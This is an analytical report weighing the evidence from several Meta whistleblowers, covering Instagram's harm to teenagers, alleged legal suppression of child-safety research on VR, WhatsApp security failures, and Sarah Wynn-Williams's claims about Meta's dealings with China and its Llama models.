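Government investigators subpoenaed him in 2023 to testify about the emails, and he realised that little had changed since he wrote them. On 7 November he appeared before a Senate subcommittee and accused Meta of a culture of "see no evil, hear no evil", according to ABC 17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress*. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that surveys like these had led to new features, such as warnings on hurtful comments, and that the company had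 introduced more than 30 tools for teenagers and their families.

Stone's reply is relevant to the charge that Meta did nothing, but it does not refute the 13% figure. Béjar's email is mainly useful as evidence of what Meta's leaders knew and when. Mosseri and Sandberg answered it, so they had at least seen his warning by October 2021. Zuckerberg's silence is harder to interpret, and Béjar's account of it was among the matters he took to court in 2026.

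### The virtual reality researchers

On 9 September 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified about Meta's virtual reality (VR) headsets to the same Senate subcommittee that had heard Béjar. They were part of a group of six current and former researchers. Whistleblower Aid (2025), the nonprofit that had also represented Haugen, says the six filed a disclosure with Congress, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US law on children's online privacy.

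A VR headset covers the user's eyes and ears. In Horizon Worlds, Meta's main social app for VR, each user controls an animated body, and strangers can walk up to it, surround it and talk to the user. Sattizahn, a neuroscientist by training, led research on users' safety in VR from early 2022. Savage joined in January 2022 and said she was the first researcher assigned to study whether VR software was safe for children. Meta had bought Oculus, the headset's maker, eight years earlier.

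#### How lawyers allegedly shaped a study

Both witnesses say Meta assigned lawyers to review their work from the first proposal to the final report.

Under a policy called the Social Issues Protocol, research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying needed extra review in advance. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) wrote that lawyers called a study of harms to children in VR too "sensitive" or "risky" and rejected it. She also needed to interview children aged 10 to 12 for Project Salsa, Meta's plan to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10. She says the lawyers took months to find a way to allow the interviews, then never gave permission. Meta had tested whether the hardware suited children of that age but, according to her, not whether the content did.

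*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes one of Sattizahn's surveys, in which 44% of VR users reported some harm in the past three weeks, most often rudeness. Harm in VR had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. Sattizahn says a lawyer then told him to remove all questions about emotional or psychological harm from future surveys. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalls that when he objected, the lawyer answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

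Sattizahn testified that lawyers required outside firms to run nearly every study, so that someone could erase anything "too sensitive" before Meta held it. There is better evidence that a Meta lawyer influenced what one researcher asked. *Hidden Harms* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing transcript, includes messages that the *Washington Post* had published and Senator Blumenthal read aloud. In one, the lawyer told the researcher to phrase a question so "that participants do not volunteer information about users under 13". The lawyer then checked whether he had asked adults directly if their children used the headsets. He had not, and the lawyer wrote, "Okay. That's great." Meta said the lawyer was helping the researcher keep to the approved aim of his study, which did not involve collecting information about children under 13.

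Sattizahn says lawyers edited the results of almost every report he published after Haugen's disclosure. They opened one report with him and told him which slides and lines to remove. Meta also told him to present the harms he had found as industry-wide problems. Researchers had to delete their raw data within 90 days, so they would soon have only their memory of any finding cut from a report.

In 2021, Haugen could open research on teenagers even though it was unrelated to her job. Sattizahn and Savage say that Meta afterwards closed internal groups, and that lawyers decided who could read a sensitive report.

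At the hearing, Senator Ashley Moody described two ways Meta had suggested to limit the risk of sensitive research, and both witnesses confirmed them. Researchers could involve a lawyer, so that attorney-client privilege would protect their messages from "adverse parties". This privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and opponents. The other way was to write more vaguely and avoid words like "illegal".

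In US law, privilege protects requests for legal advice and the answers, but not the underlying facts. Copying in a lawyer therefore doesn't make a survey result secret, though it can force an opponent into a long legal dispute to get it. MLex's *DC AG says Meta whistleblower supports motion for finding of no privilege* (2025) reports that in one such dispute, already under way, the District of Columbia's attorney general gave a court the transcript within two days of the hearing, to support a motion over documents Meta had reclaimed as privileged. Judges later ruled on whether the documents were privileged.

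#### The interview in Germany

The most serious allegation concerns an interview with a family in western Germany. LeadingAge Ohio's *Employees Say Meta Suppressed Research on Child Safety* (2025), a repost of the *Washington Post*'s story, dates the interview to April 2023 and attributes the account to two of the researchers present. The mother told the researchers that her sons did not interact with strangers in VR. Her teenage son interrupted to say that he often met strangers there, and that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. According to PBS (2025), Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the allegations. He told the senators that the team also had to delete its notes.

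Meta neither confirmed nor disputed this. It said any deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because companies must delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Both witnesses answered that the laws apply only when researchers question a young child directly or record details that identify one. They had done neither, and the mother had consented.

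Their argument is stronger under the American law than under the European one. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, whoever supplies it, and a boy is easy to identify from a recording of his mother and brother. A cautious lawyer could reasonably have wanted that recording deleted. But privacy law doesn't explain the gap in the report, because the researchers could have written that adults had propositioned a child under ten without identifying him.

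#### The documents

The six researchers supplied sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Four of them used the code names Alpha (Sattizahn), Beta (Savage), Charlie (Joshua DeFriez) and Delta (William Sevedge), so their documents have labels such as "Charlie Exhibit 4". A week after the hearing, ten senators cited many of these exhibits in a letter to Zuckerberg, which the Office of Senator Blackburn (2025) published. The table lists the main exhibits with the senators' descriptions, except for the overview of Project Salsa, which Sattizahn described.

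| Document | Exhibit | What it reportedly contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Social Issues Protocol | Charlie 4 and 33 | Extra review, in advance, for research on sensitive subjects |
| Overview of Project Salsa | Charlie 42 | Growth and retention as benefits of admitting children aged 10 to 12; the lower age as an "alternative" response to FTC pressure over underage users |
| Research on users' ages | Alpha 17 | 57.5% of "real teens" lie about their age on Quest, Meta's headset |
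| Analysis of app reviews | Alpha 49, Beta 5 and 9 | Horizon drew the most complaints about underage users, sexual violence, gambling and paedophilia |
| Research on parental controls | Alpha 59, Delta 4 | In one survey, 2% of parents had turned on Instagram's controls |
| Internal post on user reports | Charlie 1 | Instagram automatically closed reports, including those of child exploitation, if nobody acted on them within two days |

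These exhibits are good evidence that Meta had special rules for sensitive research and knew that its data on users' ages was poor. To support the charge that lawyers altered findings and ordered deletions, the senators cite three more exhibits (Charlie 36, Charlie 38 and Delta 2) and the declarations but quote none of them, so that charge depends more on what the researchers say they saw.

#### Meta's answer and two cancelled studies

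In a statement quoted by Fox News, Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies at Reality Labs, its VR division, on issues including youth safety and well-being. It also told the *Washington Post* that lawyers only give advice and never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies go ahead.

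The 180 studies are a weaker rebuttal than they appear, because Sattizahn and Savage had not alleged a blanket ban, and Sattizahn says the six whistleblowers carried out many of those studies themselves. Savage adds that an approved study may never take place, citing Project Horton, a study of how to establish users' real ages. Meta had budgeted over $1 million for it, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, approved it in 2022, but it was later cancelled.

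Meta says the division's research leaders dropped Horton because the company was already developing parental controls and a scheme that asked users to confirm their birth dates. Savage has the better argument on this point. She replies that the controls were already public when Meta approved the study, and that asking for a birth date was the unreliable method Horton was supposed to improve on.

But she and Sattizahn go too far in concluding that only Zuckerberg could have cancelled the project. Sattizahn repeats the claim in a sworn declaration that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, and says it follows from what managers told him. Zuckerberg could overrule Bosworth, but Bosworth could also have changed his mind, and no published document names the person who decided. The decision is harder to trace because, according to both witnesses, managers stopped naming Zuckerberg after Haugen's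 disclosure. Teams had previously prepared slides for "Zuck reviews" on sensitive subjects, but afterwards managers said only that work had gone up to "leadership".

The same declaration describes a second cancellation, in April 2024. Sattizahn had designed a study of how to keep users safe when Meta brought Instagram videos into VR. A research director first called the study "not viable", and later said it focused on children aged 10 to 12. Sattizahn says he emailed back a line from his research brief stating that children of that age would not see the videos, and got no reply. If Meta still has that exchange, the allegation would be easy to check.

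Meta dismissed Sattizahn that year. Senator Grassley said at the hearing that Sattizahn had warned his managers six months earlier that Meta was violating COPPA. DeFriez and Sevedge still worked at Meta when their colleagues testified. In a letter that Grassley (2026) forwarded to Zuckerberg, their lawyers say that Meta told DeFriez in January 2026 that he was losing his job, and dismissed Sevedge in May, in retaliation for their disclosures. According to the letter, Meta said the reason was a reorganisation. Meta's staff shrank by 15% in the year to September 2026, so the two job losses alone are weak evidence of retaliation. The lawyers' stronger point is that, as far as they know, each man was the only member of his team to lose his job. No court has tested the allegation.

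### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in federal court in California the day before the VR hearing. He claimed the company had fired him for reporting security failures.

Frank on Fraud (2025), a blog that summarises Baig's complaint, says the dispute began with a security exercise in September 2021. Baig found that about 1,500 engineers could copy users' data undetected, including contact lists, profile photos and location information. He told his manager at once. He did not allege that engineers could read messages, but he gave the example that one could find out where an elected official was and whom the official was messaging. His team's data also showed hijackers taking over about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day.

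Baig says he took his concerns as far as Zuckerberg and Meta retaliated against him for three years. Late in 2024, he told Zuckerberg he had also reported the company to the SEC. In early 2025, he told Meta he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US Labor Department agency that handles many whistleblower cases. Meta fired him in February 2025, within two months of the first notice and a month after the second, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

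WhatsApp spokesman Carl Woog responded that Baig lost his job for poor performance and then made distorted claims about his colleagues' work. The timing fits either version. Zuckerberg had just learned of the report to the SEC, and in the same month Meta was laying off about 5% of its staff, whom it described as its lowest performers.

Neither side appears to have announced a verdict or a settlement by December 2026. Even if Baig wins, the public might learn little about WhatsApp's security. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities violations. A jury could therefore find that Meta punished him for speaking up without deciding whether 1,500 engineers had the access he describes. Meta could address that claim publicly, since its records should show who had access to the data and whether anyone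 misused it.

### From ignoring research to preventing it

When Haugen collected her documents, Meta's staff could study awkward subjects and read one another's findings, but the leadership rejected some of the fixes they proposed. Béjar's account fits that pattern, since his survey went ahead and he got its results to the top of the company. Baig alleges something similar about security, and also alleges retaliation. Only the VR researchers say that Meta stopped its staff from finding things out.

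Sattizahn and Savage, who had both worked at Meta before Haugen's disclosure, date the change in its research rules to the months afterward. Sattizahn had earlier measured how often users of Facebook Marketplace, the company's site for second-hand goods, encountered scams, harassment and physical threats. Savage (2025) wrote in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that the controls kept tightening, so that by 2023 she could not have published her own reports from early 2022. Meta agrees that it changed the rules. In an internal document explaining them, it wrote that its "culture of openness" had to be balanced against the risks of research on "sensitive topics and populations". The company told the *Washington Post* that the aim was accurate research that product teams would use. Savage says that managers and a lawyer told her the aim was to protect researchers if their work leaked, and that lawyers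 also spoke of reducing the risk to Meta.

There is a more innocent explanation. An employee had just taken tens of thousands of pages, and reporters had quoted slides without the notes needed to understand them. Most companies would respond by restricting access and asking lawyers to check sensitive reports. Some evidence supports this reading. In another exchange that Blumenthal described, a Meta lawyer offered to help a researcher avoid certain answers in future, but said the team could not destroy the answers it already had. Sattizahn took it as a threat when lawyers told him he wouldn't want to have to testify about his research, but it could equally have been a blunt warning that courts can demand internal documents.

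Some of the new scrutiny may have come from a change in what Sattizahn and Savage studied. Both moved to VR in early 2022, just after the leak, and VR was popular with children under 13, whose data the law protects more strictly. But that can't be the whole explanation. Savage says researchers on Instagram and other products told her about similar interference, and no law on young children's data required Meta to stop asking adult women whether VR had distressed them.

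Under COPPA, a service meant for a general audience must get parental consent only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. A lawyer who wants to limit Meta's liability therefore has a reason to steer researchers away from questions that would reveal children's ages. The messages that Blumenthal read out are consistent with such advice, so legal caution could have led Meta to prevent research.

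The two explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to, and it is more useful to ask who made the final decision. Sattizahn testified that his manager agreed with him about the harm but told him to follow the lawyers anyway. He also said he knew of no other technology company that deferred to its lawyers in this way, based on his time at Sony and on colleagues who had worked at Google and elsewhere. That is a small and informal comparison. If Meta is right that its lawyers only advise, its research leaders chose to accept the advice, which makes the decisions more clearly management's own.

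Because of those decisions, nobody has a reliable figure for the harm. Savage told the senators she could not say what percentage of children in VR experience sexual solicitation or abuse, because Meta had not allowed her to do the research. When Senator Josh Hawley pressed her for an estimate, she said that any child in a social space in VR would come across something very inappropriate. She was relying partly on what she had seen whenever she put on a headset, with no study to check it against.

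## 2025: Sarah Wynn-Williams on Meta's dealings with China

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a New Zealand diplomat before she persuaded Meta to create a policy job for her in 2011. She worked on the company's relations with governments, not on its products. She mainly accuses Meta's leaders of being ready to help the Chinese government censor and monitor people in return for access to China's market, and of misleading Congress about it. Flatiron Books published her memoir, *Careless People*, on 11 March 2025, and it reached the top of the *New York Times* bestseller list. Meta called it a mix of old, already reported claims and "false accusations about our executives".

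On 9 April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, although an arbitrator had ordered her the month before to stop criticising Meta. Senator Josh Hawley, the chairman, displayed internal documents with the employees' names blacked out. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) shows that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal often made the allegations themselves and asked her to confirm them. Sometimes she answered "Correct", and sometimes "That's my understanding". The second answer suggests she was relying on documents or colleagues for those points.

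Wynn-Williams (2025) said in her written statement that she had served at the company "for nearly seven years". In her *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), a lawsuit against Meta, she dates her employment from 5 July 2011 to 24 August 2017, which is six years and seven weeks. She also says there that Joel Kaplan, then her manager, put her temporarily in charge of China policy only in January 2017, so she oversaw that work for about eight months. Many of the plans she described date from 2014 and 2015, and her evidence about those years depends more on documents.

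### Project Aldrin

China has blocked Facebook since 2009. Engadget's *Whistleblower complaint expands on claims that Facebook once built a censorship tool* describes the complaint Wynn-Williams sent to the SEC. According to the article, Meta formed a team in 2014 to develop a version of Facebook that would comply with Chinese law. The effort was code-named Project Aldrin, and Meta told only the staff who needed to know.

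Senators Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2025) quote a 2015 document, "Aldrin Security Risks", in a letter to Zuckerberg. The document lists the traditional targets of Chinese espionage, including defence secrets, intellectual property and "populations representing internal dissent", along with technical and geopolitical risks to Facebook. The senators also cite plans for staff to meet China's internet regulator in 2017, and ask Zuckerberg whether those meetings took place.

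Wynn-Williams testified from observation that Zuckerberg led this project more closely than any other she worked on, took weekly Mandarin sessions with employees and travelled to China more than to any other country. When Blumenthal asked if Zuckerberg knew of the security risks, she said it was "unthinkable that he was not aware". That is a reasonable inference given how closely he ran the project, but no document shown at the hearing recorded anyone briefing him on the risks. She also said that the lead independent director on Meta's board was "on the payroll for the China project". If true, this would weaken Meta's claim that its board provides independent oversight, but she didn't name the director and the senators showed no document about it.

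Roll Call's *Whistleblower* reports that Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". He said that Zuckerberg had been public about his interest in China, that the press had reported the details for over a decade, and that "we do not operate our services in China today." He did not deny Project Aldrin in these remarks, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025), which had opened its own inquiry a week before the hearing, wrote that internal records it had reviewed corroborated the accounts of the plan. Zuckerberg's interest was public, as Daniels said, but most of the terms his staff were discussing were secret.

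### Censorship tools and the "virality counter"

The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that Meta had built a tool to suppress posts in China. Wynn-Williams explained how it was supposed to work:

1. A "virality counter" recorded how many views each post received.
2. Once a post passed 10,000 views, the software automatically sent it for review.
3. A "chief editor" reviewed the post. This person could also turn off the whole service in a region such as Xinjiang, or on the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

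Wynn-Williams told the BBC that Zuckerberg had considered hiding viral posts until Chinese officials had checked them, according to Fortune (2025). She also testified that Chinese officials had tested the tool and asked for changes, such as better filtering of images.

Meta never opened Facebook in mainland China, so the tool had no ordinary service to censor there, but people in Hong Kong and Taiwan were already using Facebook. Wynn-Williams first testified that the counters were "not just installed but activated" in both places. Minutes later, when Blumenthal asked if the chief editor's reach was limited to mainland China, she said, "They planned to cover Hong Kong and Taiwan, is my understanding."

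Both answers could be true if Meta switched on the counters but never gave an editor the power to act on them. Meta would then have been counting views, as every social network does. If an editor did remove posts in Hong Kong or Taiwan, Meta censored real users for a government that did not control Facebook there. No published document shows which happened. CBS News' *Meta whistleblower tells senators Facebook worked "hand in glove" with Chinese government* reported that the counters were also used in mainland China, which is hard to reconcile with Facebook being blocked there.

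Hawley also showed an internal chat about a test engineers called "phase zero". He described it as an offer to take over the Chinese government's censorship, and Wynn-Williams said that was her understanding. But in the passage he read out, the engineers proposed only that Facebook itself block the traffic China was already blocking, to see "whether we can actually identify all traffic from China". A colleague called this a "good way to build trust". As worded, the test would not have cut off anyone who could still reach Facebook, though it was clearly preparation for a service that would censor.

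Blumenthal then turned to what Zuckerberg had told Congress. In 2018 Senator Patrick Leahy had asked him whether Meta would comply with Chinese censorship and whether it had built tools to do so. Zuckerberg replied that because China had blocked Facebook since 2009, Meta was "not in a position to know exactly how" the government would apply its content laws. Wynn-Williams called this inaccurate because Meta had by then been talking with Chinese officials for four years.

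The word "exactly" may make Zuckerberg's answer literally true, but the answer was still misleading if, as Wynn-Williams says, officials had tried out the tool and told Meta what to change. Blumenthal said that Meta had denied the tool's existence, and Wynn-Williams agreed. That was an overstatement, because the reply he read out avoids Leahy's question without denying anything.

### The draft offer of Chinese users' data

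The most damaging document was an email from an employee who had spoken to the China team about a "potential complication" in the negotiations. The employee wrote that, in exchange for permission to operate in China, Facebook "will agree to grant the Chinese government access to Chinese user ...". This included the data of people in Hong Kong, and the company would have to get them to accept new terms of service.

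Wynn-Williams's lawsuit quotes another internal document, which listed the plan's risks. One was that employees would be responsible for answering data requests "that could lead to death, torture and incarceration". Another was that staff might leak details showing "differences in what we say to the public vs what we do". The list shows that Meta's planners understood what handing over the data could mean for users, though its entries aren't predictions, because such lists are supposed to include the worst cases.

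The email is strong evidence of what Meta was prepared to offer, but nobody has published evidence that Meta gave China the data. Wynn-Williams's lawsuit is inconsistent about whether it did. Early on, she writes of Zuckerberg's "readiness to hand" over the data, which fits the email. Later, she writes that Facebook worked with the Communist Party by "providing the government with special access to millions of its citizens' data", as if Meta had carried out the plan.

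Hawley suggested that Meta had also broken a 2012 FTC order that barred it from misrepresenting how it protected users' privacy. That would be difficult to prove from an offer alone, because Meta's public statements described how it was treating data at the time.

### The cable and the local servers

Wynn-Williams also said that the plans put Americans' data at risk. Facebook would have been slow in China if every request had to travel to a US data centre and back, so Meta considered a faster cable across the Pacific and servers inside China.

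In her written statement, she said that Meta "built a physical pipeline connecting the United States and China", ignoring warnings that Chinese authorities could use it to intercept private messages. She added that China lacked access to Americans' data through the pipeline only because "Congress stepped in". Meta denied building such a link. *Facebook Worked ‘Hand in Glove’ With China, Ex-Executive Tells Senate Panel* (Adams, 2025) reports that the company considered an 8,000-mile cable between Hong Kong and California but abandoned it after the US government raised concerns about Chinese espionage.

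The Senate investigators' letter identifies the project as the Pacific Light Cable Network. Neither version is quite complete. The cable exists and carries traffic to Taiwan and the Philippines, but its backers dropped the Hong Kong connection in 2020. The main opposition came from the Justice Department and other federal agencies, not Congress.

The servers, known as points of presence, keep copies of data close to users so that pages load faster. Wynn-Williams testified that Meta "contemplated" putting them in China and could not have separated Chinese and American data on them. If an American exchanged messages with a friend in Shanghai, some of that data could have ended up on a server in China. Blumenthal noted that Chinese law gives the security services access to data stored in the country.

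In her written statement, Wynn-Williams said executives "decided to provide" the Communist Party with access to user data, including Americans'. When Hawley asked about the Americans' data, she answered, "Through the pop servers potentially, yes." Under questioning, she therefore described a risk that executives accepted, which is serious but different from a decision to hand the data over. She also said a security engineer had objected in writing that the project crossed the engineer's own red line but not Zuckerberg's. That is good evidence that staff raised the problem, though the remark about Zuckerberg is only the engineer's opinion. Meta responded that its services are not available in China.

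### The removal of Guo Wengui's account

Guo Wengui, a Chinese billionaire living in New York, used Facebook to accuse the families of senior Communist Party officials of corruption. In his case Meta did more than plan, because it blocked his account. The documents and statements made public give this sequence:

- A Chinese official asked Meta to deal with Guo's page. According to the meeting notes, he wanted Facebook in China but others in the government did not, so Meta needed to "demonstrate we can address mutual interests". Staff listed three options, which were to do nothing, to do something or to do more than expected.
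- In April 2017, after these conversations by Hawley's account, Meta blocked Guo's profile. It first blamed a temporary glitch.
- On 24 August Wynn-Williams left the company.
- On 1 October Meta said it had taken down a page associated with Guo and stopped him from posting on his own account, because he had published someone else's personal information.
- In November Senator Marco Rubio asked Colin Stretch, Meta's general counsel, about the case at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing.

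Hawley read out part of Stretch's testimony. Stretch had denied that China pressured Meta to block the account, and had said that Meta reviewed a report about it "through regular channels using regular procedures". Hawley called this "an outright lie", and Wynn-Williams agreed.

Hawley left out what Stretch said next, which disclosed the Chinese complaint. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes him as telling Rubio that "we did receive a report from representatives of the Chinese government". He added that Meta had handled it like any other report and "took action solely based on our policies". Quartz covered the complaint at the time in *Facebook blocked dissident Guo Wengui after the Chinese government complained*.

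Stretch's denial of any pressure is harder to defend, because an official had tied Guo's page to Meta's chances of entering China and staff had discussed how much to do in response. He may not have known about those notes, in which case his answer would be wrong but not a lie.

His claim that Meta acted "solely" on its policies is also doubtful, though difficult to disprove. Guo may well have broken the rule on personal information, but a company that wants to please a government can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly than usual. A comparison with how Meta treated similar posts by other users would help, but nobody has published one. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg the next day, in a letter reproduced in the senator's office's *‘We Look Forward to Hearing the Truth’* (2025), that the documents prove Meta acted because of Chinese pressure, but they show only that there was pressure,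 not that it was the reason Meta acted.

Wynn-Williams is also a weaker witness to the end of this episode than she appeared. She told the senators that her departure was "slightly complicated" and that she had finished at the end of 2017, but by the dates in her lawsuit, she left five weeks before Meta announced the October block. Her SEC complaint alleges that Zuckerberg agreed to crack down on the account, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted on Slashdot, but he has not answered the allegation under oath. A US jury convicted Guo of fraud in 2024, but that is irrelevant to why Meta blocked him in 2017.

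### The "$18 billion business"

Wynn-Williams told the senators that Meta's claim not to operate services in China was "another lie", because it had an $18.3 billion business there. The figure comes from Meta's annual report for 2024, in which China was its second-largest market after the United States. But Meta assigns revenue to the country where the advertiser is based, so it counts a Chinese shop's payment for an advertisement shown in Ohio as Chinese revenue.

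Her own figures point the same way. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she wrote that Meta earned over 99% of its $162 billion revenue from advertising. On those numbers, everything else it sold anywhere in the world brought in less than

1% × $162 billion = $1.62 billion.

So even if all of Meta's other sales had been in China, more than $16 billion of the $18.3 billion would have been advertising. Her percentage is slightly too high, but the correct one leads to the same conclusion. Because China blocks Facebook and Instagram, nearly all the people who see these ads must be in other countries.

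So Meta can truthfully say that it doesn't operate its main services in China, even though it earns about 11% of its revenue from Chinese companies. That revenue gives Meta a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing, which could order those companies to advertise elsewhere. But it doesn't show that Project Aldrin succeeded, because the project was meant to win Chinese users and Meta earned the $18.3 billion without them.

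Meta did offer some products in China. Wynn-Williams said it launched Oculus, its virtual reality business, there in 2014 with a strategy of "playing dumb". The Senate investigators asked for records on the Chinese launches of six apps, including a photo-sharing app called Colorful Balloons. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that Meta released that app through a local company without its own name on it. Daniels's statement that Meta does not operate its services in China "today" does not rule out these earlier launches.

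### The memoir's other claims about Meta's leaders

Wynn-Williams also writes about Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country from August 2017. Much of her account was already well known. United Nations investigators reported in 2018 that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. Meta conceded that year that it had not done enough.

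Wynn-Williams says that in 2014 a false post about Muslims led to deadly riots in Myanmar, and that Meta left it up because it had no Burmese speaker available to judge it. Meta hadn't published its rules in Burmese either. She tried for more than two years to hire someone to work on these problems, until Kaplan told her in May 2017 that "it's time to move on and get over it". Her evidence about the hiring attempt is firsthand. One extra employee might not have changed much, but Kaplan's reply, if she quotes it correctly, shows that a senior leader had heard the warning and refused to discuss it further.

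Her claim about advertising has less support. In the spring of 2017 the press reported on a leaked Facebook presentation about young Australians. According to her lawsuit, the presentation offered advertisers the chance to reach 13- to 17-year-olds when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Meta said it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state, and that nobody had used the research to target advertisements. Wynn-Williams calls this a lie. She says Meta detected when girls deleted selfies and then showed them advertisements for beauty products.

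Wynn-Williams says she learned of the practice from the leak. The document Hawley showed was a chat in which a policy director asked about research into young mothers' emotional state, and someone acknowledged "a level of behavioral targeting". The chat confirms such research existed, but behavioural targeting, or choosing advertisements based on what people do online, is ordinary industry practice. No document shown at the hearing described the deleted selfies. Her written answers also cite a patent application and a marketing guide on emotions, which show what Meta could do or wanted to sell but don't establish what it did to teenagers.

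Wynn-Williams's account of what colleagues told her is more useful. When she asked for an audit of the practice, executives told her that lawyers had discouraged using the word "audit". Years later, the virtual reality researchers described similar advice to avoid words like "illegal". Wynn-Williams also recalls a business leader saying that Meta should be "trumpeting it from the rooftops" that it could reach teenagers.

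The memoir also accuses Kaplan of sexual harassment. Meta says it investigated in 2017 and cleared him. Heidi Swartz, Meta's head employment lawyer, defended him in an open letter in May 2025, calling his conduct "above reproach". She wrote that "many employees past and present" had approached her with concerns about Wynn-Williams's behaviour. Swartz is not a neutral source, because she had dismissed Wynn-Williams herself. Some former colleagues also publicly disputed parts of the book when it came out. Wynn-Williams told the senators that people, whom she didn't name, had contacted her to say they remembered the meetings she described.

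Such disagreements matter less for her claims about China than for the conversations she recalls, because the senators have emails and notes about China that other people wrote.

### What the investigations have produced

The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked Meta for all its records on China since 2014 and set a deadline of 21 April 2025. *Sens. Johnson, Blumenthal, Hawley Open Investigation into Meta for Alleged Collaboration* (2025), published by Senator Ron Johnson's office, announced the inquiry, which also covers Wynn-Williams's claims that Meta's AI work helped China. Hawley opened a second inquiry in his own subcommittee, invited Zuckerberg to testify and told reporters that he might refer the matter to the Justice Department.

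On 11 March 2026, Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta had still "failed to fully and completely answer" their requests, including those about Project Aldrin and advertising to teenagers. Whistleblowers had meanwhile given the senators a list of document titles. The senators asked for every record that matched the file names on the list or had "previously matched" them, wording that would cover renamed files.

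In July 2026 Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again, this time about what he called Meta's "efforts to destroy Ms. Wynn-Williams with lawfare". *Hawley Investigates Meta’s Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties* (McKinnon, 2026) reports that he demanded more information about the company's legal action against her. By December neither Senate inquiry appeared to have published findings, and *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that she was still under the arbitrator's order.

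Wynn-Williams had also sent the SEC a 78-page complaint in April 2024, and she filed another with the Justice Department in March 2025. In the SEC complaint, she alleged that Meta gave China access to user data, removed American accounts at China's request and gave false testimony to Congress at least three times. She also filed a shareholder resolution asking Meta's board to investigate its activities in China, though no such resolution can pass without Zuckerberg's votes.

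Neither agency appears to have announced any action. As with Haugen's complaints, an SEC case would have to show that Meta misled investors. Meta had disclosed its revenue from China, so the case would have to depend on what the company left out about the negotiations.

Federal prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges for lying to Congress. Stretch answered Rubio in 2017 and Zuckerberg answered Leahy in 2018, so the deadline for charges over their testimony had probably passed before Wynn-Williams filed either complaint. The Senate committees have no such deadline and could still subpoena the records that Meta hasn't supplied.

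## 2025: Did Meta's AI work help China?

Wynn-Williams also told the senators that Meta had helped China catch up with the United States in AI. Her testimony and the written answers that followed it make three claims:

1. From 2015, Meta briefed Chinese officials on AI and other new technologies, "the explicit goal being to help China outcompete American companies".
2. A "straight line" runs from those briefings to Chinese military AI based on Llama, Meta's family of language models.
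3. DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3, two of China's best-known AI systems, are "built on" Llama.

Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the billions of numbers set in training) and run or adapt it. Meta published the first version in February 2023, five and a half years after Wynn-Williams left, so only the first claim can rest on what she saw at the company. For the other two, she relied on other people's reports. When Senator Hawley asked if Llama had something to do with DeepSeek, she replied, "I think it's been widely reported", according to Lima-Strong.

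### The briefings

Wynn-Williams testified that the contacts ranged from meetings with Zuckerberg and Sandberg to sessions in which ordinary engineers explained facial recognition, photo tagging, live video and data centres. In her written answers, she added that Chinese officials saw demonstrations and tested some of the technology. Senator Grassley said she had told his office that China's army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also received briefings on AI.

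She described the purpose as a sales pitch. In internal documents on its "value proposition", Meta reportedly told Chinese officials that with its help they would not have to rely on American firms such as Cisco or IBM. That fits what is known of Project Aldrin, the secret plan to bring Facebook to China, but it suggests that Meta's goal was access to the market and that help in replacing American suppliers was part of what it offered in return. She promised to give the senators these documents, which would be much better evidence than her summary of them.

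She gives few details about the AI briefings. When Grassley asked what information and technology Meta had provided, she suggested that he investigate. She gave Hawley a similar answer when he asked whether the briefings were regular. When Senator Blumenthal asked if Meta had shared AI models with Chinese security officials, she talked instead about Zuckerberg wrapping himself in the American flag.

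Some of the expertise was also already public. In her written answers, she listed networking equipment, servers, storage devices and rack designs, which are all covered by the Open Compute Project. Meta started the project in 2011 to publish hardware designs for anyone to use, and she said five Chinese companies were members. The briefings may still have been valuable, because an engineer can explain things that a published design leaves out, but nobody has published a record of what Meta's engineers said in them.

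### Military use of Llama

Roll Call connected the "straight line" remark to a Reuters story from November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The story described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions, but did not say whether anyone had put it into service.

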